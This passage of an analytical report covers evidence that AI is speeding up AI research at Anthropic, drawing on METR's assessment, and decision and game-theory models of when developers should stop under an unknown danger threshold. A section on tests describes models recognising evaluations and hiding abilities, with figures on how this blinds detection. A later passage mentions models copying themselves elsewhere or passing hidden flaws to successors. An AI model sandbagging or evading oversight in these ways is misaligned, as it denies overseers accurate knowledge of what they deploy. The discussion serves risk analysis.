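That is the best public evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. According to Infobae, METR itself gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If someone chose October 2025 as the dividing line after seeing the scores, the confidence interval is also too narrow, for the same reason that repeated checking causes false alarms in the detection test.

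Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those using the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the informal polls behind this figure as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

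METR had criticised reliance on such impressions before. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk from automated research was low, partly on the basis of a survey of how staff used its models. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. By November, METR was reporting such an acceleration at Anthropic, where people still did most of the research with AI as an assistant.

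### Whether a doubling is a takeoff

A doubled growth rate is consistent with two explanations. Growth could be accelerating towards an asymptote. In the smooth version of the growth equation, the rate doubles exactly when half the time to the asymptote has passed. Or useful assistants could have made researchers twice as productive just once, so that progress is faster than before but does not keep speeding up.

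*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) formalizes this distinction in a model with its own version of the explosion condition. A company can make rapid progress without meeting this condition, and one that has just met it can appear to be speeding up in the ordinary way. Rising capability alone therefore can't show whether the condition has been met. A monitor would have to track research ability across generations of AI, and the paper suggests that a change in this ability may be detectable before the most visible phase of acceleration.

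Watching each company separately may not be enough either. In the same model, improvements can spread between organisations so strongly that the network as a whole amplifies itself, even if no organisation would do so alone. METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic.

The assessment doesn't settle the disagreement with Naam about how far the loop is from sustaining itself. A doubling of speed shows that AI contributes a lot to research. Only the next few generations of models will show whether that contribution grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

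### Tests that stop working

Existing tests become less useful for detecting acceleration as models improve. METR's time horizon, a common measure of autonomy, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. If the next model had a time horizon of 20 hours and the one after that 200, the same test would give nearly the same result for both. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, systems went from a success rate of about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, so the test can't register further acceleration.

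Harder tests take time to write, but a model that recognises when it is being tested is a more difficult problem. Capability tests depend on the model doing its best, and tests of conduct depend on it behaving as it would in real use. A model that can tell a test from real use could undermine either kind of test, whether because it has a goal of its own or because its training happened to reward different behaviour in test-like situations.

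Hypothetical numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and has a test that detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if half of the models with the ability would recognise the test and hide it, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 12%. Repeating the test hardly helps if a model that recognised it once will recognise it again.

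Models' ability to recognize tests could also distort measurements of speed. If stronger models were more likely to hold back, benchmark scores could level off just as real capabilities took off. The monitor in the detection test would then see ideas arriving at a steady or slowing rate and confidently conclude that no takeoff was under way. Records of real work, such as how long projects take and how much human help they need, are a useful check because they don't depend on a staged test. A model could also hold back at work, but that would at least slow the research that makes a takeoff dangerous.

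### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Most people outside the companies see only released models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used only public data and found the evidence ambiguous. A jump in performance on longer tasks was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

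METR's data on unreleased models strengthened the evidence that AI progress is speeding up. The Indian Express reports three of these models, with training runs that finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress could still explain the data from public models alone, but this explanation fails once the internal models are included. Published estimates of the speed-up also rose. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports a model's tests and risks, put it at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider would have needed those models to notice the difference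 early enough.

Anthropic's official disclosures also lagged behind. METR judged that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". So outsiders who don't have the measurements can find it hard to tell whether a company has passed even a written policy threshold.

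*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gradual view of takeoff, which it traces to the researcher Paul Christiano. On this view, each improvement reaches the market and has visible effects before the next big advance, so society gets regular warnings. But progress could also accelerate inside laboratories before they deploy much of the result. Capability might then grow gradually, as this view predicts, without society getting those warnings.

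An outside inspection like METR's gives the public only part of what a developer knows about its own progress. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement, although METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

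Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially valuable and would show other developers how to go faster. The argument is self-serving for a company about to sell shares to the public, but it has some merit, because the evidence that best explains why research is speeding up probably also shows how to speed it up. Giving inspectors or governments confidential access avoids some of this problem, but everyone else then has to trust them.

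### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters disagree about whether a takeoff will happen, when it would start and how long it would take. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise, but notes that some people see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories for takeoff speed, which range from minutes or days for a fast takeoff to decades or centuries for a slow one.

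The nearest dates come from people who extend recent trends. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. thezvi considers progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid takeoff. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. Todd's dates extend an automated share that rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, a very short record for projecting progress on the last and perhaps hardest tasks.

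Experts have also misjudged much shorter periods. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. They were wrong about the present speed of research at a single company, which is surely easier to judge than the date of a takeoff.

Even a single, fairly precise estimate of r leaves a wide range of possible dates. Li and colleagues fit a probability distribution to a published 90% interval for r, from 0.73 to 2.09. This gives about a 74% chance that r is above 1; otherwise, full automation leads to no explosion. If r is above 1, the median wait for the asymptote in the smooth version is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Those figures apply only once AI does all the research, and nobody knows when that will be.

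Disagreement about dates is also only a rough guide to uncertainty about the threshold. A person's date depends on both the level of capability they consider dangerous and how fast they expect AI to reach it, so people who agree on the level can give different dates, and people who give the same date can have quite different levels in mind. METR's assessment was a reason to move the dates closer, but not evidence of how capable an AI has to be before self-improvement becomes dangerous.

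## What a single developer should do

A company with no rivals would still have to decide how far to take AI self-improvement. Its best choice is a useful benchmark, because any risk that racing companies take beyond it must come from the race.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a developer can go one small step further. If the step is safe, the developer gains whatever the extra capability is worth. If the step crosses the danger threshold, everything at stake is lost. The hazard rate is the chance of crossing, so the developer should advance as long as

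gain from one more step > hazard rate × everything that would be lost

For example, suppose capability x is worth x, and a catastrophe would destroy that value and do 100 in further harm. One more point of capability then adds 1 and puts x + 100 at risk. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that ends at b, the hazard rate inside the range is 1/(b − x). The two sides of the rule are equal when x + 100 = b − x, so the developer stops at x = (b − 100)/2, or at the bottom of the range if that is higher.

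Wide uncertainty about the threshold can lead even a lone developer to risk catastrophe. If the threshold lies between 100 and 200, the developer stops at 100 and takes no risk, because the next point would gain 1 but carry a 1% chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 2. If the threshold lies between 100 and 400, the same point has an expected loss of only 0.67, so the developer goes on to 150 and accepts a one-in-six chance of catastrophe.

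The wider range also has a higher average, which accounts for part of the difference. The table separates the two effects.

| Where the threshold lies | Developer stops at | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | just below 150 | 0% | almost 150 |
| 100 to 200 (average 150) | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 50 to 250 (average 150) | 75 | 12.5% | 53 |
| 100 to 400 (average 250) | 150 | 16.7% | 108 |
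| Known to be 250 | just below 250 | 0% | almost 250 |

If the average threshold stays at 150, wider uncertainty makes the developer stop earlier but take more risk. The threshold could now be as low as 50, and staying below every possible threshold would mean giving up too much capability. So whether uncertainty makes a lone developer "more careful" depends on whether "careful" means building less capable AI or being less likely to cause a catastrophe.

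The answer also depends on whose losses the developer counts. On the range from 100 to 400, a developer that counted only half of the 100 in damage from a catastrophe would stop at 175 and run a 25% risk. One that ignored that damage and cared only about losing its own x would stop at 200 and run a one-in-three risk. If the damage were 200 or more and the developer counted all of it, it would not go beyond 100.

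Uncertainty about a catastrophe's impact affects the rule through the average loss. A developer that cares only about averages makes the same choice whether a catastrophe is certain to cause a loss of 100 or equally likely to cause a loss of 0 or 200. But a 1% chance that the loss is 20,000 adds 200 to the average by itself, which is enough to keep this developer at 100.

The rule's weakness is that it looks only one step ahead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no threshold exists, and otherwise it lies between 100 and 200. At 100, the next point only just breaks even, and every later point up to 200 is a bad bet. Beyond 200 there is no more danger. A developer that could go all the way to 400 would have an even chance of gaining 400 or losing 100, which averages 150 and beats stopping at 100. A large enough gain beyond the dangerous range can therefore justify crossing it, even if no single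 step within it is worth taking. Arguments for building superintelligence in the near future rely on a gain of that kind.

### Learning from safe steps

If a crossing is immediately apparent, a developer that reaches 150 without catastrophe knows that the threshold lies higher. This is no reason to go further than planned, because the hazard rate is already conditional on having reached that point safely. At 150, the threshold could lie anywhere from there to 400, and advancing one more point carries a 0.4% chance of losing 250, an expected loss of exactly 1. The developer advances once, as planned, and stays at 150.

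Moving in small steps reduces the risk only if some warning appears between steps or the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards. Otherwise, fifty one-point steps from 100 to 150 carry the same total risk as a single jump.

Economists Tsur and Zemel worked out this pattern for natural resources in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*. They studied a well that salt water permanently ruins if the water table falls below an unknown level. They found that when the critical level is known, the best policy always leads to the same water table, but when it is unknown, the manager should keep the water table where it is if it lies anywhere within a certain range.

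Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, prove a more general version, assuming a hazard rate that never falls as the level rises. A planner who starts low should advance to the bottom of the interval. A planner who starts inside it should stay put, because advancing is too risky and the present level has proved safe. So a developer that had rushed to 200 on the range from 100 to 400 without causing a catastrophe should stay there, although it should never have gone past 150. Two developers with the same beliefs and aims can therefore end up at different levels because one was reckless earlier.

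Planners in climate models also accept some risk of this kind. In simulations by Lemoine and Traeger, possible tipping points raise the optimal carbon tax by a growing amount over time and lower the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C, but the planner still allows some warming. The loss from tipping depends on how well the planner responds to the changed climate, unlike the fixed loss of 100 above. An AI developer with good emergency plans would likewise have less to lose, so it could justify going further under the stopping rule.

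### When harm comes late

Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. The ice may crack some time before it breaks, and how badly the skater fares depends on how far away the shore is when it breaks. In their model, the planner can't see the crack. Crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe after a random delay, and until then nothing looks different.

The developer therefore has to keep track of the probability that an earlier step has already triggered a catastrophe, which Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 400, and a developer jumps from 100 to 150. If that jump crosses the threshold, harm follows after two years on average, with a constant chance each month until it arrives. The legacy is 16.7% right after the jump. If no harm appears, it falls to 13.5% after six months, 6.9% after two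 years and 1% after about six years. A company that trains a new model every few months would therefore take each step before it had learned much about whether the last several were safe.

In the model in Guillouet and Martimort's *Acting in the Darkness* (2026), crossing the tipping point increases the rate at which a catastrophe tends to arrive. Each month without a catastrophe is therefore still good news, because it makes it a little more likely that the planner hasn't crossed. They call the influence of this news on the planner a "Pseudo-Learning Effect".

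Delay changes the stopping rule in two ways. A later loss weighs less today. With an average delay of two years and a discount rate of 5% a year, it counts for about 91% of its full size. Even a developer that somehow knew it hadn't crossed yet would then stop at 162 instead of 150. The other change is that the developer may already be doomed. In Liski and Salanié's model, when the planner advances and then stops for good, the stopping point satisfies

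gain = d × [(1 − π) × hazard rate × damage + π × extra damage]

where d is the discount for delay, π is the legacy, and the extra damage is how much worse a catastrophe already on its way becomes if the planner goes one step further. If π is 0, this is the ordinary stopping rule with a discount. If π is 1, the planner can no longer cause the catastrophe, and only the extra damage matters.

A high legacy can therefore push the planner in either direction. If going further would make the coming catastrophe hardly any worse, the planner becomes a fatalist and takes the benefits while they last. In a simulated pandemic, a planner who cares mainly about the economy settles at an infection level of 50 if sure that the health system isn't already on course to collapse, and at 110 if sure that it is. If the damage depends strongly on the level when the catastrophe happens, the planner retreats. A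 planner who cares mainly about saving lives starts with a complete lockdown and relaxes it as the quiet continues, until infections return to their starting level but no higher. A higher legacy makes the lockdown last longer but doesn't change the final level.

Liski and Salanié don't discuss AI, but the distinction matters there too. If the harm would come from a model in wide use, withdrawing the model or limiting what it may do could make a late catastrophe smaller. A developer that fears it has crossed the threshold should then pull back at once, and might reasonably return to the same level after a long enough quiet period. If the model has already copied itself elsewhere or passed hidden flaws on to its successors, pulling back achieves less, and the fear of having crossed the threshold becomes a reason to carry on. A company that already wants to carry on has a motive to believe it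 is in this second situation, so that belief needs better evidence than most.

### When to launch

So far, the only drawback of staying put has been that the developer forgoes further gains. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a great many people also die as a result. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than people might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares developing AI to a dangerous operation offered to a heart patient who will soon die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI development often do.

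The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A launch with a chance P of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any P below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

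A developer can also wait while safety research lowers P. The launch is then safer, but it comes too late for those who die in the meantime, about 2.5% of people per year if they have 40 years left on average. If P shrinks at a rate g, Bostrom's assumptions imply that the developer should launch once P has fallen to about 0.024/(0.025 + g). The table applies this rule to an initial risk of 50%.

| Rate at which safety research reduces the risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait from 50% |
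|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69% or less | none |
| 5% a year | 32% | 8.7 years |
| 10% a year | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 50% a year | 4.6% | 4.8 years |

The wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting saves too few people to make up for those who die in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the wait is soon over. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future, or who wouldn't risk the life they have for a chance at a much longer one. Both attitudes usually lengthen the wait, but caring less about the distant future shortens it if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

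Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and get its help. Progress may be very rapid for weeks or months, then fairly rapid for perhaps a year, before returns diminish. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Speeding up development can even make sense if it brings the productive pause sooner.

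During the pause, the developer should use test results to decide when to launch. Bostrom models a system whose initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99% and which fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The developer launches the system early if it keeps passing and holds it back if it keeps failing. The tests are good at catching very dangerous systems but poor at finer distinctions. For example, a system with a 20% risk of killing everyone would pass three tests in a row about half the time.

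This is a strong case, but it depends most on the assumption that only people alive today count. A developer that cared about the survival of humanity, including all future generations, would count only the dangers that could end humanity, not ordinary deaths. If those dangers came to 0.1% a year, and safety research reduced the launch risk by 10% a year, the developer should wait until the risk was about 1%. Starting from 50%, that would take 39 years instead of 9.5. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse this perspective too but left it out for length. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent. When a commenter on the forum post predicted that people would quote the paper that way, the reply was that the paper's perspective might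 be only one component of a more plausible ethical view.

People alive today wouldn't agree on a launch date either. With safety progress of 10% a year, the same calculation implies that someone with 10 years left to live should accept a launch risk of 50%, and someone with 60 years left only 14%. Selfishness can also undo some of the benefit of safety research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety techniques might therefore lead some of them to launch who would otherwise have waited.

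A more practical problem with the plan to hurry and then pause is that the danger threshold is hidden. Bostrom admits that there may be no single moment of launch, but assumes one to keep his model simple. With recursive self-improvement, a system can do its most dangerous work inside the company, by helping to build its successor. If the threshold lies there, a developer that hurries may cross it before the pause begins. The plan works only if the developer can recognise when to stop and keep the system contained while studying it.

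### Whether speed can lower the risk

Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival may have a reason to hurry. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from being at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one. A world with nuclear weapons faces state risk every year, even if no one invents anything new.

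With state risk, the total danger from a level of technology is its yearly hazard times the number of years spent at that level. If a dangerous period would last 20 years with a hazard of 0.5% a year, going through it twice as fast cuts the total from about 10% to about 5%. Stopping in the middle is the worst choice, because any constant hazard, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe. Growth may also bring safety indirectly, because richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to spend more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect the hazard to rise and then fall, and faster growth brings the safer period closer.

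The gain from skipping dangerous years can be small, even on assumptions that favour speed. In one worked example, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and skipping ten such years raises it by only 0.7 percentage points.

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If society doesn't adjust its safety policy, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk of covering the same ground by 2^(ζ−1). The total risk stays the same if ζ is 1, doubles if ζ is 2, and falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5. A fixed threshold with a visible crossing corresponds to ζ = 1, because the chance of having crossed it depends only on how far the developer has gone. But if a developer learns from each step how to make the next one safer, and that learning takes time, ζ is likely to be above 1.

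In the newer version of their paper (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a more guarded passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can be a limit to how fast growth should be if rushed experiments are disproportionately dangerous, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

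This argument doesn't apply directly to a company that is automating its own research. The results about state risk assume that all technology speeds up together, so protective and dangerous inventions arrive sooner by the same amount. Faster AI research might speed up medicine and defence too, but not necessarily by as much. In the models where wealth brings safety, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments use that wealth well. They say their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies.

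In one example, technology makes the world more dangerous as it advances, while protective measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving for good. If it grows in proportion to time or faster, the chance is zero. A lone developer's best speed therefore depends on whether its safeguards improve because the AI improves or because people have had more time to work on them. If AI can do most of the safety research, hurrying reduces safety less. If the work has to wait for long experiments, for people to understand the results, or for governments to pass laws, a faster developer is less prepared when it reaches each new level.

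## How rivalry changes the choice when the threshold is unknown

A developer with no rivals can stop when the next step is no longer worth the risk. A developer with rivals also has to consider what stopping would achieve, because another developer may continue and cross the threshold, exposing everyone to the danger.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (reviewed by Kraus in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a parable about an unseen threshold. As *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* retells it, people climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung that is. The post objects that experience with AI so far doesn't fit this picture, and that the book discusses accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never the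 many that worked. This is a fair reason to doubt that AI has a deadly top rung, but a good record can't rule one out, because every rung below the top would seem safe.

Rivalry makes it harder for AI developers to stop advancing, especially if whoever gets furthest wins a prize. Developers who hold back still die with everyone else if a rival crosses the threshold, and they lose the prize if nobody does.

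### The boldest player sets the risk

Polborn models a contest of this kind between N players, which could be companies or states. They all choose x, the freedom they give their AI, at the same moment, and the highest choice sets the risk at F(highest x). If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. With two players at levels x and y, the one at x wins with probability

x^α / (x^α + y^α)

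and each further player adds a term to the denominator. The exponent α (alpha) measures how much relative strength matters. If α is 3, a player with a 10% stronger AI than its only rival wins 57% of the time. If α is 30, the same lead wins 95% of the time.

A catastrophe costs every player 1. Without one, the winner gets π and the losers get 0, so a player's expected payoff is

[1 − F(highest x)] × chance of winning × π − F(highest x)

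The number π measures how much a player wants to win relative to how much it fears catastrophe. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept at most a 9% chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into certain victory. Compton's first reaction to the fear of igniting the atmosphere was that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance. Polborn interprets this reaction as a π of 0.

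Now suppose one company is below the leader. If it moves up to the leader's level, its chance of winning rises and F stays the same, because the leader has already set F. So the company always does better by catching up, even if it thinks the leader is being reckless. In any equilibrium where the companies don't choose at random, they are therefore all at the same level.

No company gains by going lower alone, so a shared level is stable as long as no company wants to go higher. The company with the largest π has the most reason to go higher, so it alone determines which levels are stable. In Polborn's two-company example, with an α of 30 and a π of 0.1 for both, the risk is 41.7%. If both had a π of 0.01, the risk would be 6.9%. If only one did, the risk would still be 41.7%, because the more cautious company would match the other's level. A safety rule that binds only the more cautious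 company therefore does not reduce the risk in this model.

For the same reason, maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium. If a player's rival has lifted every restriction, keeping its own only reduces its chance of winning. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in expecting players to settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that they would if they moved one after another. When they move simultaneously, this outcome isn't guaranteed. The percentages here are the lowest risks that rivals could sustain, and in the two-player examples every higher level of shared risk is also stable.

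### How far two rivals go

Polborn's condition is a version of the lone developer's stopping rule in which the gain from another step is a better chance of winning. Suppose all N players are at level x and one of them considers going 1% further. Its chance of winning rises by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, each worth a hundredth of π. The chance of crossing the threshold is the hazard rate times 1% of x, and crossing would cost the player 1 plus its expected prize of π/N. The step doesn't pay if

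[(N − 1)/N²] × απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ x × hazard rate

Polborn calls the right-hand side the survival elasticity. It is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls if the leader goes 1% further. Restraint fails if this elasticity is too small or if α is too large.

With two players and a π of 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.071 if α is 3 and 0.714 if α is 30. In the second case, a player will go 1% further whenever that carries less than a 0.714% chance of catastrophe. In Polborn's example, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 up to some limit. At 41.7% of the way to the limit, going 1% further covers 0.417 of the remaining 58.3 percentage points, a 0.714% chance of catastrophe. So the players stop there, having accepted a 41.7% risk of catastrophe. If α is 3, they stop at 6.7%.

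Both of these players would refuse a 41.7% risk even if accepting it guaranteed victory. Each expects a payoff of −0.39, which is worse than the 0 they would get by losing safely. Neither can get that 0 by giving up alone, because the other player's AI would still determine the risk.

These percentages don't depend on how high the threshold could be. If the players think it could be as high as 200, they go to a capability of 83, and if they think it could be as high as 400, they go to 167. They estimate the risk at 41.7% either way, so optimism about the threshold makes them go further without making them safer. If the threshold can actually be no higher than 200, going to 167 carries a risk of 83%.

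A more decisive contest can remove restraint altogether. Suppose that even an unrestricted AI had only a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the same two players and any α above 42, the only equilibrium would be for both to lift every restriction, even though each fears catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win.

With a single player, the left-hand side of the condition is 0, so that player has no reason to take any risk. Polborn's players value a stronger AI only because it helps them win. The lone developer in the earlier examples also valued capability for its own sake, so it accepted some danger even without a rival.

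### How wide a range restraint can survive

If both companies know that the threshold is 150, they can both stop just short of it. Going further would make catastrophe certain, and stopping earlier would reduce a company's chance of winning. The competition is as intense as before, but this equilibrium carries no risk of catastrophe.

Some uncertainty about where the threshold lies needn't change that. If it lies between 100 and 200, the survival elasticity at 100 is 1, which is above 0.714, so both companies can stay at 100 even with an α of 30. If the range is 100 to 300, the elasticity at 100 is only 0.5, so both go to 125 and accept a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. Polborn doesn't give these two cases, but they follow from the condition, and neither company would gain from a larger jump in either case.

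On the wider range, rivalry leaves both companies worse off. If both are at 100, each expects a payoff of 0.050. A company that moves to 101 adds a 0.5% chance of catastrophe but wins 57% of the time, which raises its expected payoff to 0.052. Its rival then catches up at no further risk, and each company's expected payoff falls to 0.045. The incentive to move ahead lasts until both reach 125, where each expects −0.081. On the narrower range, the first step adds a 1% chance of catastrophe and would lower the company's expected payoff to 0.047, so neither company takes it.

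The next table shows the lowest level that two companies can sustain for ranges of different widths. In every case the average threshold is 150, π is 0.1 and α is 30.

| Where the threshold lies | Both stop at | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | just below 150 | 0% |
| 125 to 175 | 125 | 0% |
| 90 to 210 | 90 | 0% |
| 75 to 225 | 94 | 12.5% |
| 50 to 250 | 104 | 27% |
| 0 to 300 | 125 | 42% |

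A little uncertainty makes the rivals more careful, because both stop at the bottom of the range of possible thresholds, where they are safe. Once the range is wider than about 88 to 212, they go past the bottom, and more uncertainty increases both capability and danger. The lone developer in the earlier table kept pulling back as the range widened. The rivals push further because, when every threshold in the range is equally likely, the hazard rate (the risk that the next step crosses the threshold, given that earlier steps haven't) depends only on the distance to the top of the range, so a higher top makes each step seem safer.

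The decisiveness of the contest matters at least as much as the width of the range. With an α of 3, the two companies would stay at 100 unless the threshold could lie above 1,500. So a government that can't narrow the uncertainty might still keep rivals at a safe level by making a small lead worth less.

Polborn makes three assumptions that matter here. The first is that players can become safer only by accepting less capability, so a company can't reduce its risk by spending more on safeguards while keeping its lead. The second is that going further adds risk but no expense. If it were expensive, as training frontier AI is, less eager players might stop at a lower level of capability, and Polborn accepts that with steep enough costs, a decisive contest would no longer end all restraint. The third is that all the players agree on F, which companies working on AI plainly don't.

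### Two rivals or ten

Polborn concludes that two players are the worst case, provided that the most reckless player values winning no more than avoiding a catastrophe. In Polborn's model, a small lead matters less against many rivals, while a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it kills. With an α of 30, going 1% further raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 57% against one rival, but only from 10% to 13% against nine. More competitors usually make a shared problem worse, because each bears less of the harm it causes. When many factories use one lake, for example, each owner suffers only a small part of the damage from its own waste.

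The proof uses the condition above, which considers only small steps, and the result is much weaker when companies can also take larger ones. For ten companies with an α of 30, the lowest sustainable risk under that condition is 21%. But a company that then moved 8% further than the others would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 53%, while adding less than two percentage points to the risk. The last column of this table uses Polborn's full equilibrium condition, which rules out profitable steps of any size.

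| Companies | Lowest risk, counting small steps only | Lowest risk, counting leaps too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |
| 20 | 12% | 31% |

Two rivals are still the worst case, but ten are only a little safer. The table also assumes that every company has the same π. In practice, the tenth company to enter might want to win more than any of the first nine did, and it would then set the level for all of them. Polborn's claim that having more developers isn't necessarily harmful is defensible, but the model is a poor argument for encouraging more to enter.

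### When each company makes its own estimate

The number of companies also matters if they disagree about where the threshold is, because the company with the highest estimate will go furthest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is a problem even when everyone involved wants only the common good.

In one model, any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, such as releasing a risky discovery. Each member estimates the action's value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful by one standard deviation of the error, one person alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. Adding people makes the average estimate more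 accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth.

The same arithmetic applies to an unknown threshold. Suppose the threshold is 150, and five developers each estimate it independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 11.6 points too high on average. If all five stop 10 points short of their own estimates, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them crosses the threshold. To reduce that chance to 5%, each must leave a margin of 23 points, while a lone developer would need only 16 for the same risk.

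Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical example. In 1939 Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

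Developers can pool their estimates. The average of the five developers' estimates has a standard deviation of only 4.5. If they can't communicate, each can allow for the fact that its own judgement matters only when it is the most optimistic. In one example, with errors as large as the real differences between good and bad actions, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated value is at least one standard deviation above zero. A vote also works well, because one extreme estimate can't decide it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, and they kept to this until a conference agreed on guidelines the following February. National laws help less if the action affects the whole world, because the country with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to permit it.

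Pooling estimates is harder for rivals than for altruists, because the data behind a company's estimate may be commercially valuable. The developers' errors are also unlikely to be independent if they read the same research. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all five, the most optimistic developer overestimates the threshold by about 8 instead of 12, but averaging their estimates doesn't remove the common half of the variance.

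Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. They suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone may have helped them. Requiring everyone's consent can create the opposite bias, against acting. If every signatory must ratify a treaty, the most pessimistic signatory can block it, so a pause on AI development could fail because a single government misjudged the pause's value.

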